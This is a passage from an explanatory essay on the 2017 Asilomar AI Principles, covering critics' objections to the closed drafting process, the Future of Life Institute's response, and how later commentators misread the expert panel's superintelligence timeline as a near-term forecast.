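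The Guardian published a broader objection on 1 February 2017, less than a month after Asilomar. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) approved of what the principles promote, such as secure AI and shared prosperity, but found them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". They complained that a selected group had spoken for a public that had no part in the discussion.

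The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the 2015 meeting closed "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". After Asilomar, it described the principles as "material for vigorous discussion" and not as the last word. It opened web pages where anyone could comment on each principle, and in November it invited both critics onto its podcast for *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). The episode's announced topics included how the public could have a say in its future.

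Encouraging candour is a good reason to meet in private, but it doesn't determine who should be invited. The public comments also came after the vote. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, people should post only what they would say in a seminar or another professional setting, whereas the critics wanted a messy debate.

Greene offered a better defence of moving quickly. He told Conn that it is easiest to agree that powerful AI should serve everyone before anyone knows which company or country will have it first. Whoever gets it may then feel differently. A long public consultation could miss this opportunity, and nobody could estimate how long the opportunity would last without forecasting AI progress.

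The critics' objection applies much more to the principles than to the forecasts. Whether a company may build superintelligence for its own benefit is a question of values, and a computer scientist's opinion on it counts for no more than anyone else's. The forecasts concern a factual question, when a machine will match the human mind. Polling a representative sample of the public on it would be more democratic, but probably not more accurate.

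### How the panel acquired a date

Some outsiders took the Asilomar panel as a forecast that superintelligence was near. In 2019 Rufo Guerreschi of the Trustless Computing Association wrote that all the panelists agreed it "may be just years or a decade away". The Marketing AI Institute reported that the panelists' answers of days or years were about how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Guerreschi wrote as if that interval had started in January 2017.

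The difference can be several decades. A panelist who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence ten years later would be forecasting superintelligence in 2055, but on Guerreschi's reading the forecast would be 2027. Even Kurzweil, who gave one of the earliest dates, did not expect human-level AI until 2029, twelve years after the panel. The word "may" weakens Guerreschi's claim, since each of the nine panelists might have admitted some small chance of superintelligence within a decade, but the written accounts don't show that anyone asked them. Guerreschi quotes Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hassabis and Musk at length, and none of the quotations contains a date for superintelligence.

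The mistake began much earlier than 2019. Big Think, reporting on the panel, described the arrival of superintelligence as just a matter of when and gave the range of "days to years" without mentioning the starting point. In April 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, that a panel of nine experts at a recent conference had all agreed that superhuman AI was "inevitable and not far away". If he meant the Asilomar panel, he also left out Bostrom's "probably" and Harris's exception for catastrophes.

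Kelly wanted to refute the idea of superhuman AI and Guerreschi wanted governments to prepare for it, so a panel that sounded certain was useful to both. Guerreschi inferred from the supposed date that the panelists "therefore" mostly agreed on an urgent need for international governance. He also quoted Hassabis, who worried that competing developers would cut corners on safety, and Bostrom, who worried that none of them could risk slowing down. Those concerns are reasons to prepare rules before a race begins, whether it ends in 2027 or 2055.
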